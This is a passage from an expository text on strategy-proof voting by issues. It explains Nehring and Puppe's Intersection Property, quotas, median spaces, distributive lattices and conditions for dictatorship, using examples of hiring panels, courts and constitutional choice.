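The Intersection Property guarantees an outcome at every profile. Suppose the votes produced a set of properties that cannot all hold. This set would contain a critical family, and the supporters of each property in the family would form a winning coalition. By the Intersection Property, some voter would belong to all these coalitions. That voter's peak would then have every property in the family, which is impossible because no outcome has them all.

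Conversely, if we can choose a winning coalition for each property in a critical family so that no voter belongs to all the coalitions, the rule can fail to produce an outcome. We can give each voter a peak that has every property in the family except one whose coalition they are missing from. Such a peak exists because, when any one property is removed from a critical family, some outcome has all the others. Every member of a coalition then supports its property, so all the properties win, but no outcome has them all.

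### From coalitions to quotas

For anonymous rules, the Intersection Property reduces to one inequality for each critical family. Suppose there are n voters and a property needs m votes to win, so its negation needs n + 1 − m. A winning coalition of m voters leaves out n − m. Winning coalitions for the properties in a critical family can be chosen with no common member exactly when the groups they leave out can cover the whole electorate, that is, when the sizes of those groups add up to at least n. The Intersection Property therefore requires the sum of n − m over the properties in each critical family to be at most n − 1.

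If we set q = (m − 1)/(n − 1), this becomes

- q(H) + q(not H) = 1 for every property H;
- the sum of 1 − q(G) over the members G of each critical family is at most 1.

These are quotas in the same sense as on a line. Conversely, any quotas that satisfy the two conditions give a strategy-proof onto rule, provided ties are impossible. Nehring and Puppe rule out ties by requiring that qn not be a whole number unless q is 0 or 1, so a quota of one half needs an odd number of voters.

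On a line with whole-number budgets, take the critical family "at least 7" and "at most 4". The quota for "at most 4" is 1 minus the quota for "at least 5", so the inequality reduces to

q(at least 5) ≤ q(at least 7).

This is the familiar condition that quotas never fall as the budget rises.

When three outcomes have no structure, "is a" and "is b" form a critical family, so the quotas for a and b must add up to at least 1. The same holds for the other two pairs, so the three quotas must add up to at least 3/2. But "is not a", "is not b" and "is not c" also form a critical family, which requires the three quotas to add up to at most 1. No anonymous rule can satisfy both requirements.

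### Hiring at least one of three candidates

Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the quotas for hiring the three candidates. The quotas for rejecting them are 1 − q₁, 1 − q₂ and 1 − q₃. The three rejections form a critical family, so

(1 − (1 − q₁)) + (1 − (1 − q₂)) + (1 − (1 − q₃)) ≤ 1,

which simplifies to q₁ + q₂ + q₃ ≤ 1. If the quotas are equal, each can be at most one third. The reason is easy to see when the panel splits evenly among 100, 010 and 001. Each candidate has the support of one third of the panel, and at least one of them must get the job.

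The table shows some possible rules for a panel of seven.

| Votes needed to hire each candidate | Quotas | Sum | Always hires someone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | Yes |
| 4, 4, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 7, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 4, 4, 4 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 3/2 | No |

Under the first rule, seven members cast at least seven votes for three candidates, so some candidate gets at least three. Under majority voting, no candidate gets the required four votes if three members want only the first candidate, two want only the second and two want only the third.

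The low quotas can lead the panel to hire more people than any member wants. If three members want only the first candidate, three want only the second and one wants only the third, the first rule hires two people. The panel cannot simply raise a quota to prevent this, because the three quotas already add up to 1 and raising one means lowering another.

The seven outcomes form a graph with 111 in the middle and the other six in a ring around it. The property "hire the first candidate" is the square 100, 110, 111, 101, and the other two hiring properties are also squares. The inequality arises because every outcome lies in at least one of these three squares.

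Nehring and Puppe (2010) give the general version in *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation*. If a panel must hire at least k of K candidates, where k ≥ 1, any K − k + 1 rejections form a critical family, so equal hiring quotas can be at most 1/(K − k + 1). A panel that must hire at least eight of ten candidates can again use quotas of up to one third.

### A simpler test than the 1997 condition

Barberà, Massó and Neme's condition of the same name has the same purpose, but it requires a separate check at every infeasible point. Barberà and colleagues acknowledge in their 1998 paper that the condition is not simple and that its effects need careful study for each feasible set.

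Critical families greatly reduce the checking needed for the panel with ten candidates. The panel has 56 feasible outcomes and 968 infeasible ones, and the 1997 condition must be checked at every infeasible one. Apart from properties paired with their negations, the critical families are the 120 sets of three rejections. With equal quotas, these sets all give the same inequality, so only one inequality needs to be checked.

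Where both conditions apply, they permit the same rules, since each holds exactly when the separate votes always produce a feasible outcome. Nehring and Puppe's is easier to use because it checks only the smallest contradictions, and every larger contradiction contains one of these. It also makes clear which features of a space restrict the rules, and their later results build on this. The advantage of the 1997 condition is that it carries over to continuous space, as in the 1998 paper, whereas Nehring and Puppe assume finitely many outcomes.

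### Two premises and a conclusion

Three judges must decide whether two parties had a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is liable. By law, the defendant is liable exactly when the contract was valid and the defendant broke it. If 1 means yes and 0 means no, the consistent answers to the three questions, in order, are 000, 100, 010 and 111.

Suppose the judges hold the positions 111, 100 and 010. Two of the three accept that there was a contract and two accept that there was a breach, but only one accepts liability. Majority voting on each proposition gives 110, which contradicts the law. This problem, known as the discursive dilemma, is a standard example in judgement aggregation, the study of how groups can combine their members' judgements on connected propositions.

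We can use the critical families to look for better quotas. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the quotas for accepting contract, breach and liability.

| Critical family | Inequality | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Liability, no contract | (1 − q₃) + q₁ ≤ 1 | q₁ ≤ q₃ |
| Liability, no breach | (1 − q₃) + q₂ ≤ 1 | q₂ ≤ q₃ |
| Contract, breach, no liability | (1 − q₁) + (1 − q₂) + q₃ ≤ 1 | q₃ ≤ q₁ + q₂ − 1 |

Combining the first and last rows gives q₁ ≤ q₁ + q₂ − 1, so q₂ must be 1. The second and last rows give q₁ = 1 in the same way, and then q₃ must also be 1. The only anonymous rule therefore accepts each proposition if all the judges accept it and rejects it otherwise. This rule is consistent but unattractive, because in a court of 100 judges, one dissenter could make the court deny that a contract existed.

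Giving up anonymity does not help much, because the critical families then force all three propositions to have the same winning coalitions, and the overlap of any two winning coalitions must also win. The court therefore accepts a proposition exactly when every judge in some fixed group accepts it. If the group has one member, that judge is a dictator.

A court could instead take majority votes on contract and breach and deduce the verdict. This always gives a consistent result, but it isn't strategy-proof. If the judges' positions are 111, 100 and 010, the court finds the defendant liable. The judge with position 100 believes there was a contract but no breach. If this judge falsely votes that there was no contract, the court's position becomes 010 and the defendant is not liable. A judge who cares mainly about the verdict would prefer this outcome. Such a preference is single-peaked, since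 neither 010 nor 111 is between 100 and the other.

### Abstract Arrowian aggregation

The court example involves two theories, judgement aggregation and strategy-proof voting. Judgement aggregation usually starts from people's beliefs, without assuming that they have preferences over the group's conclusions or an incentive to lie. It often requires independence, meaning that the group's position on each proposition depends only on its members' positions on that proposition. The theory of strategy-proof voting starts from incentives, but on a rich single-peaked domain it leads to the same rules.

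Nehring and Puppe (2010) generalize this connection to functions that combine several "evaluations" in a property space, such as sets of judgements, committees or rankings, into one. A function is a monotone Arrowian aggregator if it satisfies independence, respects unanimous agreement and never rejects a property because it has gained support. These aggregators are exactly the rules of voting by issues that satisfy the Intersection Property. If voters' peaks are treated as evaluations, the aggregators are also exactly the strategy-proof onto rules on a rich domain. Nehring and Puppe then use a relation called conditional entailment to determine which property spaces allow only dictatorships.

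The name comes from Arrow's theorem, which fits the same framework if each evaluation is a ranking. A ranking of three alternatives amounts to yes-or-no answers to "is a above b?", "is b above c?" and "is c above a?", and the answers cannot be all yes or all no. A committee that must appoint one or two of three applicants faces the same restriction. The quotas must add up to at least 2 to rule out three yeses and at most 1 to rule out three noes, so neither problem has an anonymous rule.

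Anonymous rules exist if the group needs only a "better than" relation without cycles, not a full ranking. With K alternatives, accepting "a is better than b" only when more than 1 − 1/K of the voters agree is enough to prevent cycles. The relation may leave many pairs undecided. In a Condorcet cycle with three voters and three alternatives, for example, no pair has more than two-thirds support, so every pair is left undecided.

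The result also depends on how we describe the evaluations. Nehring and Puppe consider rankings that may contain ties and describe each one by its lower sets. A lower set consists of an alternative and everything ranked no higher than it, so the ranking A-B-C has the lower sets {C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}. If an odd number of voters decide by majority which sets are lower sets of the group ranking, the result is always a ranking. Any two accepted sets share a supporter, and the lower sets of that voter's ranking are nested, so the accepted sets are nested too. If three voters have the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, only the full set has a majority, and the group ranks all three alternatives equally.

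This avoids the cycle, but it can ignore unanimous preferences. Suppose the rankings are C-D-A-B, D-A-B-C and C-A-B-D. The only accepted sets are {A, B, D} and the full set, so A and B tie even though every voter prefers A to B. Vannucci (2022), in *Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation*, calls such ties stalemates and finds that they can occur under anonymous strategy-proof rules with many otherwise attractive features. Nehring and Puppe leave the reader to judge whether their construction solves Arrow's problem.

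Ranking every outcome is often harder than choosing one. Nehring and Puppe consider voters whose preferences are single-peaked on a graph and look for monotone Arrowian rules that produce a full group ranking. If the graph stays connected no matter which single outcome we remove, only dictatorships qualify. The graph of two or more yes-or-no projects is an example, even though voting by committees can choose a single outcome there without a dictator. On a line, majority voting among an odd number of voters gives a consistent ranking. Lines are the only connected graphs with a rule under which no voter alone controls the group's ranking of any pair of outcomes.

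### Rankings that never produce a majority cycle

Voting by issues is also useful on some domains that are not single-peaked. A Condorcet domain is a set of strict rankings for which majority voting never produces a cycle. It is closed if the majority ranking of any odd number of voters whose rankings are in the domain is also in the domain. Puppe and Slinko (2015) show in *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property* that every closed Condorcet domain has a large class of strategy-proof rules.

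The rule treats each voter's whole ranking as an evaluation and holds a vote on every pair of outcomes. On a closed Condorcet domain, every critical family has two members, so the winning coalitions need to meet only one further condition. If every ranking in the domain that puts x above y also puts z above w, then a coalition that wins for "x above y" must also win for "z above w". The votes then always produce a group ranking in the domain, and the rule chooses the top outcome in that ranking.

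No voter can gain by lying. Suppose an honest report leads to x and a lie leads to y, which the voter prefers. Under the lie, y is at the top of the group ranking and therefore above x. The voter truly ranks y above x, so replacing the lie with the truth takes no support away from "y above x". The group ranking under the honest report must then also put y above x, which contradicts x being at its top.

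These rules can depend on more than voters' peaks. Suppose a village must choose between leaving a field empty (a), building a hall (b) and building a car park (c). Residents who want the field left empty rank a first, and all the others rank it last, so the possible rankings are abc, acb, bca and cba. If three residents have the rankings acb, bca and cba, majority voting gives cba, and the village builds the car park. If the first resident's ranking were abc, which has the same peak, the village would build the hall. A rule that requires unanimity to leave the field empty and otherwise chooses between the hall and the car park by majority is also strategy-proof.

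A domain is "single-crossing" if its rankings can be placed in a line so that each pair of outcomes changes order at most once. Puppe and Slinko note that Alejandro Saporiti had already identified the same anonymous rules for these domains and shown that no other anonymous rule is strategy-proof. They left open whether any closed Condorcet domain has other anonymous strategy-proof rules.

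## Why do median spaces and distributive lattices allow majority voting on every issue?

Majority voting on every issue always gives an outcome on a line or a cube, but it can leave a hiring panel with nobody and a court with a contradictory verdict. Whether it can fail depends on the size of the critical families. Two majorities of the same electorate always share a voter, so two incompatible properties can never both win. Three majorities may have no voter in common, so three properties that are compatible in pairs but not all together may all win. Nehring and Puppe show that majority voting avoids this problem exactly when every three outcomes have a compromise that lies between each pair of them.

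### Three equivalent conditions

A median of three outcomes is an outcome that lies between each pair of them. On a line, it is the middle one. Three outcomes have at most one median. If they had two, some property would hold for one median but not the other. But at least two of the three outcomes both have that property or both lack it, and every outcome between those two must match them. Both medians lie between those two outcomes, so they can't differ on the property.

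A property space is a median space if every three outcomes have a median. For any odd number of voters from three upwards, the following conditions are equivalent:

1. Majority voting on every issue gives an outcome at every profile.
2. Every three outcomes have a median.
3. Every critical family has exactly two members.

To show that the first condition implies the second, take any outcomes x, y and z. Let one voter have peak z, half of the other voters have peak x, and the remaining half have peak y. Any property that two of the three outcomes share then has majority support, so the chosen outcome has it. The chosen outcome is therefore between each pair of x, y and z.

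Next, suppose every three outcomes have a median but some critical family has three or more properties, including G₁, G₂ and G₃. Some outcome x has every property in the family except G₁, some y has all except G₂, and some z has all except G₃. The median of x, y and z has G₁ because y and z share it, G₂ because x and z share it, and G₃ because x and y share it. It also has any other properties in the family because all three outcomes have them. This is a contradiction, because no outcome can have every property in a critical family.

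Finally, if every critical family is a pair, the Intersection Property only requires two majorities to overlap, and they always do.

The hiring panel fails the second condition. Any two of the outcomes 100, 010 and 001 share one rejection, so the median of all three would have to be 000, which is infeasible. In the court example, the median of 111, 100 and 010 would accept the contract and the breach but deny liability.

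With three voters, majority voting selects the median of their peaks. Each voter prefers it to the other two voters' peaks, because it lies between their own peak and each of those. The median therefore beats any peak that differs from it by two votes to one. For any odd number of voters, the majority outcome also minimizes the total distance to the peaks, if distance is the number of steps from neighbour to neighbour. Neighbours in a median space differ on exactly one issue, so the distance between two outcomes is the number of issues on which they disagree. Majority voting minimizes the disagreement on each issue separately. (It can still be inefficient, for example on a cube with three projects.)

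Majority voting is one of many rules that work on a median space. If a critical family has two members, one of them implies the negation of the other. The Intersection Property therefore only requires that when one property implies another, every coalition that wins for the first also wins for the second. On a cube, the decision on one project implies nothing about any other, so the committees can be chosen freely. On a line or grid, a coalition that can pass "at least 7" must also be able to pass "at least 5".

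### Neutral rules exist only on median spaces

A rule of voting by issues is neutral if every property has the same winning coalitions. Nehring and Puppe prove that a rich single-peaked domain has a neutral, onto and strategy-proof rule without a dictator if and only if the space is a median space and there are at least three voters.

Two voters are not enough. A coalition wins on an issue exactly when the remaining voters lose, so one of the two must win alone, and under a neutral rule that voter wins on every issue.

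To see why the space must have medians, suppose there is a neutral rule without a dictator. Take a winning coalition that would lose if any member left. It has at least two members, since a voter who wins alone would be a dictator. Let Ann be a member, and choose any outcomes x and z. Suppose the other members have peak x and everyone outside the coalition has peak z. Ann's vote then decides every issue on which x and z differ, and she cannot change the result where they agree. Her option set is therefore exactly the set of outcomes between x and z.

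On a rich domain, option sets are gated. So for any third outcome w, Ann's option set contains a gate that is between w and x and between w and z. The gate is also between x and z because it is in her option set, so it is the median of x, z and w.

If the rule must also be anonymous, the only possibility is majority voting on every issue, and the number of voters must be odd. An even number of voters can use a neutral rule that treats them unequally. For example, a committee of four could give its chair two votes and require three of the five votes on every issue.

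Outside median spaces, an anonymous rule must give at least one property a quota of two thirds or higher, which is far from majority voting. This is because some critical family has at least three members, and the values of 1 − q for its members add up to at most 1, so at least one of these values is no more than one third. When the panel of seven uses equal quotas to hire at least one of three candidates, three votes are enough to hire a candidate, but five are needed to reject one. The court is further from majority voting, since it needs unanimity to accept any proposition.

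### Protecting a status quo

Some groups want to favour an existing arrangement, such as a constitution. Suppose seven voters choose an outcome in a median space where x is the status quo, and each property of x needs only three votes, so its negation needs five. If three voters have peak x, the outcome is x, even if the other four agree on another outcome.

This rule always gives an outcome. Two incompatible properties cannot both belong to x. If one does, a coalition of three and a coalition of five must overlap, and if neither does, two coalitions of five must overlap.

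Nehring and Puppe call this a minority veto rule. In general, such a rule has a family of coalitions, each of which can secure x if all its members have x as their peak. The family must include two coalitions with no member in common, and every coalition that overlaps with all those in the family must also belong to it. If the rule is anonymous, this means fewer than half of the voters can secure x.

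A minority veto rule exists for every status quo if and only if the space is a median space. Suppose x, y and z have no median. The properties that at least two of them share are then incompatible, so they contain a critical family. Each outcome lacks at least one property in this family, and no two lack the same one. The family therefore contains a property that only y lacks and another that only z lacks. Both are properties of x, so two disjoint coalitions can win for them, which violates the Intersection Property.

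The hiring panel shows the difficulty. Suppose three of the seven members could secure 100, which means hiring only the first candidate. Three votes would then have to be enough to reject either the second or the third candidate. If four members have peak 010 and three have peak 001, the panel rejects the second and third candidates, and nobody votes for the first.

A majority can still secure 100 under a consistent rule, for example if the first candidate needs one vote to be hired and the other two need four each. Three members can also secure 111 if each candidate needs three votes. Some outcomes can therefore have a minority veto rule even in a space that lacks medians elsewhere.

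### Which spaces have medians?

The table lists the main kinds of median space.

| Space | Example | Median of three outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Line | Budgets | The middle budget |
| Tree | Sites on roads without loops | The point where the routes between the sites meet |
| Cube | Sets of projects | The projects that at least two of the sets include |
| Grid | A budget and a number of opening hours | The middle value on each coordinate |
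| Product of trees | Sites for two facilities, each on its own road network without loops | The meeting point on each network |
| Distributive lattice | Sets of policies, some of which require others | The policies that at least two of the sets include |
| None of these | Four corners of a town square, with a dead-end street leading off each | If the outcomes are the ends of three dead ends, the middle one of their three corners |

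A line is a tree that is also a grid, and a grid is a product of trees that is also a distributive lattice. Before Nehring and Puppe, separate papers had studied lines, trees, cubes and grids. All four are median spaces, which is why they allow strategy-proof rules that share power.

The town square shows that a median space need not be a tree, a product or a lattice. It is not a tree because it has a loop. It is not a product because every outcome in a product has at least two neighbours, and the end of a dead end has only one. It is not a lattice because every outcome in a finite lattice lies between the lowest and the highest. At most two of the four ends could be the lowest and highest, and the other ends do not lie between any two other outcomes.

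More generally, any connected part of a two-dimensional grid is a median space if each of its rows and columns is unbroken. This explains why a bare majority was enough for two kinds of spending under a fixed budget, but not for three. With two kinds, the feasible plans form a triangle that meets this condition. With three kinds and a budget of 8, the properties "spend at least 3" on each kind form a critical family, since any two of them fit within the budget but all three would cost at least 9.

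### What voters' preferences look like on a median space

Nehring and Puppe show that a preference on a median space is generalized single-peaked if and only if it is convex and separable.

- **Convex:** Suppose the only shortest path from x to z passes through y. If the voter likes y less than x, they like z less than y.
- **Separable:** If two steps between neighbours change the same property in the same direction, the voter either likes both steps or dislikes both.

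A tree has only one shortest path between any two outcomes, and convexity alone is enough. On a cube, two outcomes that are not neighbours always have several shortest paths between them, so only separability matters.

Both conditions apply on a grid. If the library trustee dislikes raising the budget from 5 to 6, convexity means they also dislike raising it from 6 to 7 with the same hours. Separability means they dislike the step from 5 to 6 whatever the hours. This form of separability is weaker than the one Border and Jordan assumed, because it restricts only single steps. Whether the trustee prefers a budget of 3 or 6 may still depend on the hours.

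Single-peaked preferences can fail to be convex outside median spaces. In the committee that appoints one or two of three applicants, a member with peak 110 ranks 001 last. The only shortest path from 101 to 011 passes through 001, so this member's satisfaction falls and then rises along the path, which means the member's single-peaked preference is not convex.

A stronger version requires additive preferences with diminishing returns along every unique shortest path between two points. Nehring and Puppe show that these preferences form a rich domain on every median space, so the same strategy-proof onto rules apply to them.

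### Joins, meets and distributivity

Lattices are useful when outcomes have a natural order, even one that leaves some pairs unranked. For sets of projects, we can place one set above another if it contains all of the other's projects. The library alone and the pool alone are then unranked, because neither set contains the other.

The join of x and y, written x ∨ y, is the lowest outcome that is at or above both. Their meet, x ∧ y, is the highest outcome that is at or below both. An ordered set is a lattice if every two outcomes have a join and a meet. When the outcomes are all possible sets of projects, the join is the union and the meet is the intersection. On a grid, the join takes the larger value on each coordinate and the meet takes the smaller.

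A lattice is distributive if

x ∧ (y ∨ z) = (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ z)

for all x, y and z. Unions and intersections of sets obey this law, and every finite distributive lattice has the same structure as some family of sets that is closed under both operations.

An outcome y lies between x and z in a lattice if x ∧ z ≤ y ≤ x ∨ z. For sets, this means that y contains everything that x and z both contain, and nothing that neither of them contains. In a distributive lattice, the median of any three outcomes is

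(x ∧ y) ∨ (y ∧ z) ∨ (x ∧ z).

For sets, each meet contains the items that both voters in a pair want, and the join is the union of these meets. The result therefore contains an item exactly when at least two of the three voters want it.

### Choosing a constitution

Nehring and Puppe illustrate distributive lattices with a group of countries, such as European Union members, choosing which policies to decide by majority vote. They suggest that the countries cannot decide defence by majority without also deciding at least some foreign policy that way. Suppose the same is true of trade. There are then five feasible sets of policies to decide by majority: the empty set, foreign policy alone, foreign policy with either defence or trade, and all three. These sets form a distributive lattice but not a grid.

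Suppose three countries must choose a constitution.

| | Foreign policy | Defence | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Country B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Country C | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | No | No |

The outcome is majority voting on foreign policy alone, which is no country's favourite. The formula gives the same result. A and B share only foreign policy, and neither shares anything with C, so the join of the three meets is foreign policy.

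This method cannot select defence without foreign policy. Every country that votes for defence also votes for foreign policy, so if a majority votes for defence, a majority also votes for foreign policy. The countries could require unanimity for defence and a majority for foreign policy, but not the reverse. If A and B wanted both and C wanted neither, the reverse rule would approve defence and reject foreign policy.

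A different form of requirement can make majority decisions inconsistent. Suppose that adopting majority voting on both foreign policy and trade would require adopting it on defence, although either could be adopted without defence. If one country wants majority voting on all three, another only on foreign policy and the last only on trade, majorities approve it for foreign policy and trade but reject it for defence, which violates the requirement. Two decisions together imply a third, as in the court example, so the critical family has three members.

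Single-peakedness also requires each country to want or oppose majority voting on a policy regardless of which other policies are decided by majority. Nehring and Puppe point out that this excludes countries that care about how many policies are decided by majority, since one policy could then substitute for another.

### Strategy-proof rules as formulas

We can write other rules on a distributive lattice in a similar way. For every coalition S, take the meet of its members' peaks, which is what they all support. If certain coalitions win on every issue, the outcome is the join of these meets over all the winning coalitions. To let a coalition win on some issues but not others, we can limit its influence with a fixed outcome a(S):

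outcome = ⋁ over all S of (a(S) ∧ ⋀ of the peaks in S).

For the empty coalition, the term is a(∅), which the outcome always includes. In the constitutional example, let a(S) be foreign policy and trade for every pair of countries, all three policies for the full group, and the empty set for smaller coalitions. Defence then needs unanimity, while the other two policies need a majority. On a line, the formula is a mirror image of Moulin's, with a maximum of minimums in place of a minimum of maximums.

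Savaglio and Vannucci (2014), in *Strategy-proofness and single peakedness in bounded distributive lattices*, prove that these are all the strategy-proof rules that depend only on peaks. The lattice must have a lowest outcome, ⊥, and a highest, ⊤, but it may be infinite. The rule need not be onto. They also show that these are exactly the rules built by taking medians repeatedly, starting from the voters' peaks and fixed outcomes.

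To see why medians are enough, fix all reports except one, and let g(x) be the outcome when the remaining voter reports x. Strategy-proofness requires g(x) to lie between x and any other outcome the voter can obtain. Let a = g(⊥) and b = g(⊤). Since a lies between ⊥ and g(x), it is at or below g(x). Likewise, b is at or above g(x). So g(x) lies between a and b, and also between x and each of them, which makes it the median of a, x and b.

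Repeating this for every voter leaves only the peaks and the 2ⁿ outcomes at profiles where each voter reports ⊥ or ⊤. For example, consider Barberà's two-voter rule on the line from 0 to 10, with a({1}) = 3 and a({2}) = 7 in Moulin's formula. If both voters report 0 the outcome is 0, and if both report 10 it is 10. If only voter 1 reports 10 it is 7, and if only voter 2 does it is 3. For peaks x₁ and x₂, the rule is therefore

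median of { median(0, x₂, 3), x₁, median(7, x₂, 10) }.

With peaks 1 and 8, the inner medians are 3 and 8, so the outcome is the median of 3, 1 and 8, which is 3.

Conversely, every rule built from medians in this way is strategy-proof. Always choosing one voter's peak is strategy-proof, and so is always choosing a fixed outcome. The median of three such rules gives the majority result among them on each issue. If extra support never hurts a property under any of the three rules, it cannot hurt that property under their median.

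In *Strategy-proof aggregation rules and single peakedness in bounded distributive lattices*, Savaglio and Vannucci (2019) add a third equivalent description, a meet of joins instead of a join of meets.

### The diamond and the pentagon

Every lattice that is not distributive contains a copy of the diamond or the pentagon, two small lattices that show how medians fail without distributivity.

For the diamond, suppose an organization has departments A, B and C. It can keep them separate, merge two of them or merge all three. We place one plan above another if it unites all the departments that the other unites. The lowest plan keeps all three separate, the highest merges them all, and the three partial mergers lie in between.

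Merging A with B and B with C unites all three departments, so the join of any two partial mergers is the full merger. The meet of any two is complete separation. If x, y and z are the three partial mergers, x ∧ (y ∨ z) equals x, but (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ z) is complete separation, so the distributive law fails.

If three voters want different partial mergers, the median formula gives complete separation. Swapping its joins and meets gives (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z) ∧ (x ∨ z), which yields the full merger. The two formulas would always agree in a distributive lattice.

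Single-peakedness also fails, because no strict ranking with the merger of A and B as its peak is single-peaked. All five plans are between any two partial mergers, so such a ranking would have to place the merger of B and C both above and below the merger of A and C.

The pentagon also has five outcomes. Four are ranked 0 < a < c < 1 from bottom to top. The fifth, b, is above 0 and below 1 but unranked relative to a and c. For peaks a, b and c, the original formula gives a, and the version with joins and meets swapped gives c. Both a and c are between every pair of peaks, so there is no single median.

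Here the formula can also reward lying. A voter with peak c may have the single-peaked ranking c, 1, a, 0, b. If the other peaks are a and b, an honest report leads to a. If the voter reports 1 instead, the outcome is

(a ∧ b) ∨ (b ∧ 1) ∨ (a ∧ 1) = 0 ∨ b ∨ a = 1,

which they prefer.

### Two meanings of single-peakedness on a lattice

Savaglio and Vannucci's theorem holds for two domains. The first consists of generalized single-peaked preferences, with ties allowed between two outcomes when neither lies between the peak and the other. The second consists of preferences that Savaglio and Vannucci call unimodal, where every outcome between x and z is a compromise that the voter does not consider worse than both x and z.

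On a line, generalized single-peakedness and unimodality differ only in their treatment of ties, but with two projects no preference satisfies both definitions. Suppose a voter wants both the library and the pool. A generalized single-peaked preference ranks "neither" strictly last. A unimodal preference cannot rank "neither" below both "library only" and "pool only", because "neither" is between them. It also cannot rank "neither" above either one, because each is between "neither" and the voter's peak. A voter with a unimodal preference must therefore be indifferent between "neither" and their less preferred single project.

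Savaglio and Vannucci consider the second definition more natural for lattices because it applies to the whole betweenness relation, not only to outcomes between the peak and something else. The first seems more plausible for a council choosing projects, since few people who want both a library and a pool would be indifferent between a pool and neither just because they prefer the library.

Their theorem also assumes that rules depend only on peaks, whereas Nehring and Puppe derive this from strategy-proofness and richness. However, the theorem covers infinite spaces. For example, suppose an odd number of examiners each give every student a mark, which can be any number from 0 to 100. The possible lists of marks form an infinite distributive lattice, and majority voting gives each student their median mark.

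### When only joins exist

Some median spaces, such as trees with three or more ends, are not lattices. Savaglio and Vannucci (2022), in *Strategy-Proof Aggregation Rules in Median Semilattices with Applications to Preference Aggregation*, extend the approach to finite ordered sets in which every two outcomes have a join but may lack a meet. Such a set is a median join-semilattice if it satisfies two conditions:

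- The outcomes at or above any given outcome form a distributive lattice.
- If each pair among three outcomes has a meet, all three have a common meet.

The median is now (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z) ∧ (x ∨ z). The meets in this formula always exist. Any two of the three joins have one of the original outcomes as a common lower bound, so the first condition gives them a meet, and the second condition then gives all three a meet.

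Any finite median space can be ordered this way. We choose one outcome as the top, and place x above y if x lies between y and the top. For three villages whose roads meet at a junction, we can put the junction at the top and the villages below it. The junction is then the join of any two villages and the median of all three.

The strategy-proof rules again hold a separate vote on each of a set of basic properties, and extra support for a property never makes it lose. Savaglio and Vannucci assume that rules depend only on peaks and that voters consider any outcome between their peak and y at least as good as y. Their own richness condition requires that, for any x and y, some voter with peak x considers the outcomes between x and y, and no others, at least as good as y. Like Nehring and Puppe's R2, this condition rules out any further opinions shared by all voters with the same peak.

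Their main application is aggregating rankings that may contain ties. The join of two rankings contains every comparison in either one and any that follow from them. Majority voting is here the vote on lower sets that Nehring and Puppe described. With an odd number of voters, Savaglio and Vannucci show that it is the only anonymous strategy-proof rule that chooses one of the submitted rankings whenever voters submit at most two different ones. The ranking it chooses also minimizes the total distance to the voters' rankings, where distance is counted in steps that each merge two adjacent groups of tied alternatives or split one group in two.

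This does not contradict Arrow's theorem, because the group's ranking of two alternatives can depend on how voters rank a third. In the earlier example with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the group was indifferent among all three alternatives. If the third voter changes to A-C-B, a majority accepts {B, C} as a lower set, and the group ranks A above B and C, even though no voter has changed their ranking of A and B.

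Vannucci uses the result to study who controls the list of alternatives. If voters submit a proposed list and a ranking of all possible alternatives at the same time, both the lists and the rankings form median join-semilattices, so anonymous strategy-proof rules can settle both. If the group instead settles the list first and then asks for rankings, Vannucci uses Arrow's independence condition to prevent manipulation of the list. Together with a minimal requirement that the rule respond to different voters, this condition leaves only the rule that always ranks all alternatives equally.

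Semilattices without medians need a different treatment, and *On Strategy-Proofness and Semilattice Single-Peakedness* (2020) studies a form of single-peakedness that suits them.

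## Which spaces admit only dictators, and which still treat voters equally?

A panel that must hire at least one of three candidates cannot always use majority voting, but it can give its members equal votes by setting a low quota of votes for hiring each candidate. If the panel is also barred from hiring all three, it has no anonymous rule. Nehring and Puppe explain such differences by tracing how the power to settle one issue carries over to others.

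### How winning coalitions carry over

A property H conditionally entails a property G, where G is not the negation of H, if some critical family contains both H and the negation of G. The members of a critical family cannot all hold, so when the rest of the family holds, H implies G. For the hiring panel, the three rejections form a critical family. If the panel rejects the third candidate, then rejecting the first means hiring the second, so "reject 1" conditionally entails "hire 2".

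Whenever H conditionally entails G, every coalition that wins for H also wins for G. If a coalition won for H but not for G, the remaining voters would win for the negation of G, and the two coalitions would have no voter in common. This would violate the Intersection Property, which requires winning coalitions for H and for the negation of G to share a voter because H and the negation of G belong to the same critical family.

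Any group that can reject one candidate can therefore hire either of the others. A panel of seven can require five votes to reject and three to hire, but not the reverse.

A coalition that wins for one property also wins for any property reached from it by a chain of conditional entailments. Nehring and Puppe call a space totally blocked if such a chain leads from every property to every other. They prove that the strategy-proof onto rules on a rich single-peaked domain are all dictatorial if and only if the space is totally blocked.

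This theorem comes from Nehring and Puppe's unpublished 2005 manuscript. Their *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation* (2010) includes it with the manuscript's main theorems on local dictators, anonymity and neutrality. They stated all of these theorems for monotone Arrowian aggregators, but only the dictatorship theorem for strategy-proof rules too. The others also hold for strategy-proof rules on a rich domain, because the two kinds of rule coincide there. The results below on cycles, public goods and the spread of local dictators are in the manuscript but not in the 2010 paper.

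### A chain through the 6-cycle

The committee that appoints one or two of three applicants corresponds to the 6-cycle. Apart from pairs of opposites, its critical families are the three appointments and the three rejections. If the committee appoints applicant 3, then appointing applicant 1 rules out applicant 2. If it rejects applicant 1, then rejecting applicant 2 means appointing applicant 3. Continuing in this way gives the chain

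appoint 1 → reject 2 → appoint 3 → reject 1 → appoint 2 → reject 3 → appoint 1.

It passes through all six properties and returns to its start, so the space is totally blocked and every property has the same winning coalitions.

We can find the dictator by starting with a winning coalition that would lose if any member left. Let Ann be a member. Since the coalition loses without her, Ann and the voters outside it form another winning coalition. The three appointments are a critical family, so any third winning coalition must include a voter who belongs to both of these. Only Ann does, so she belongs to every winning coalition. The other voters cannot win without her, so she wins alone on every issue.

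This argument works for any totally blocked space, because each has a critical family with at least three members. If all critical families were pairs, conditional entailment would be ordinary implication, and no chain of implications could lead from a property to its own negation, as total blockedness requires. The earlier test based on gated sets misses the 6-cycle because any two neighbours there form a gated set.

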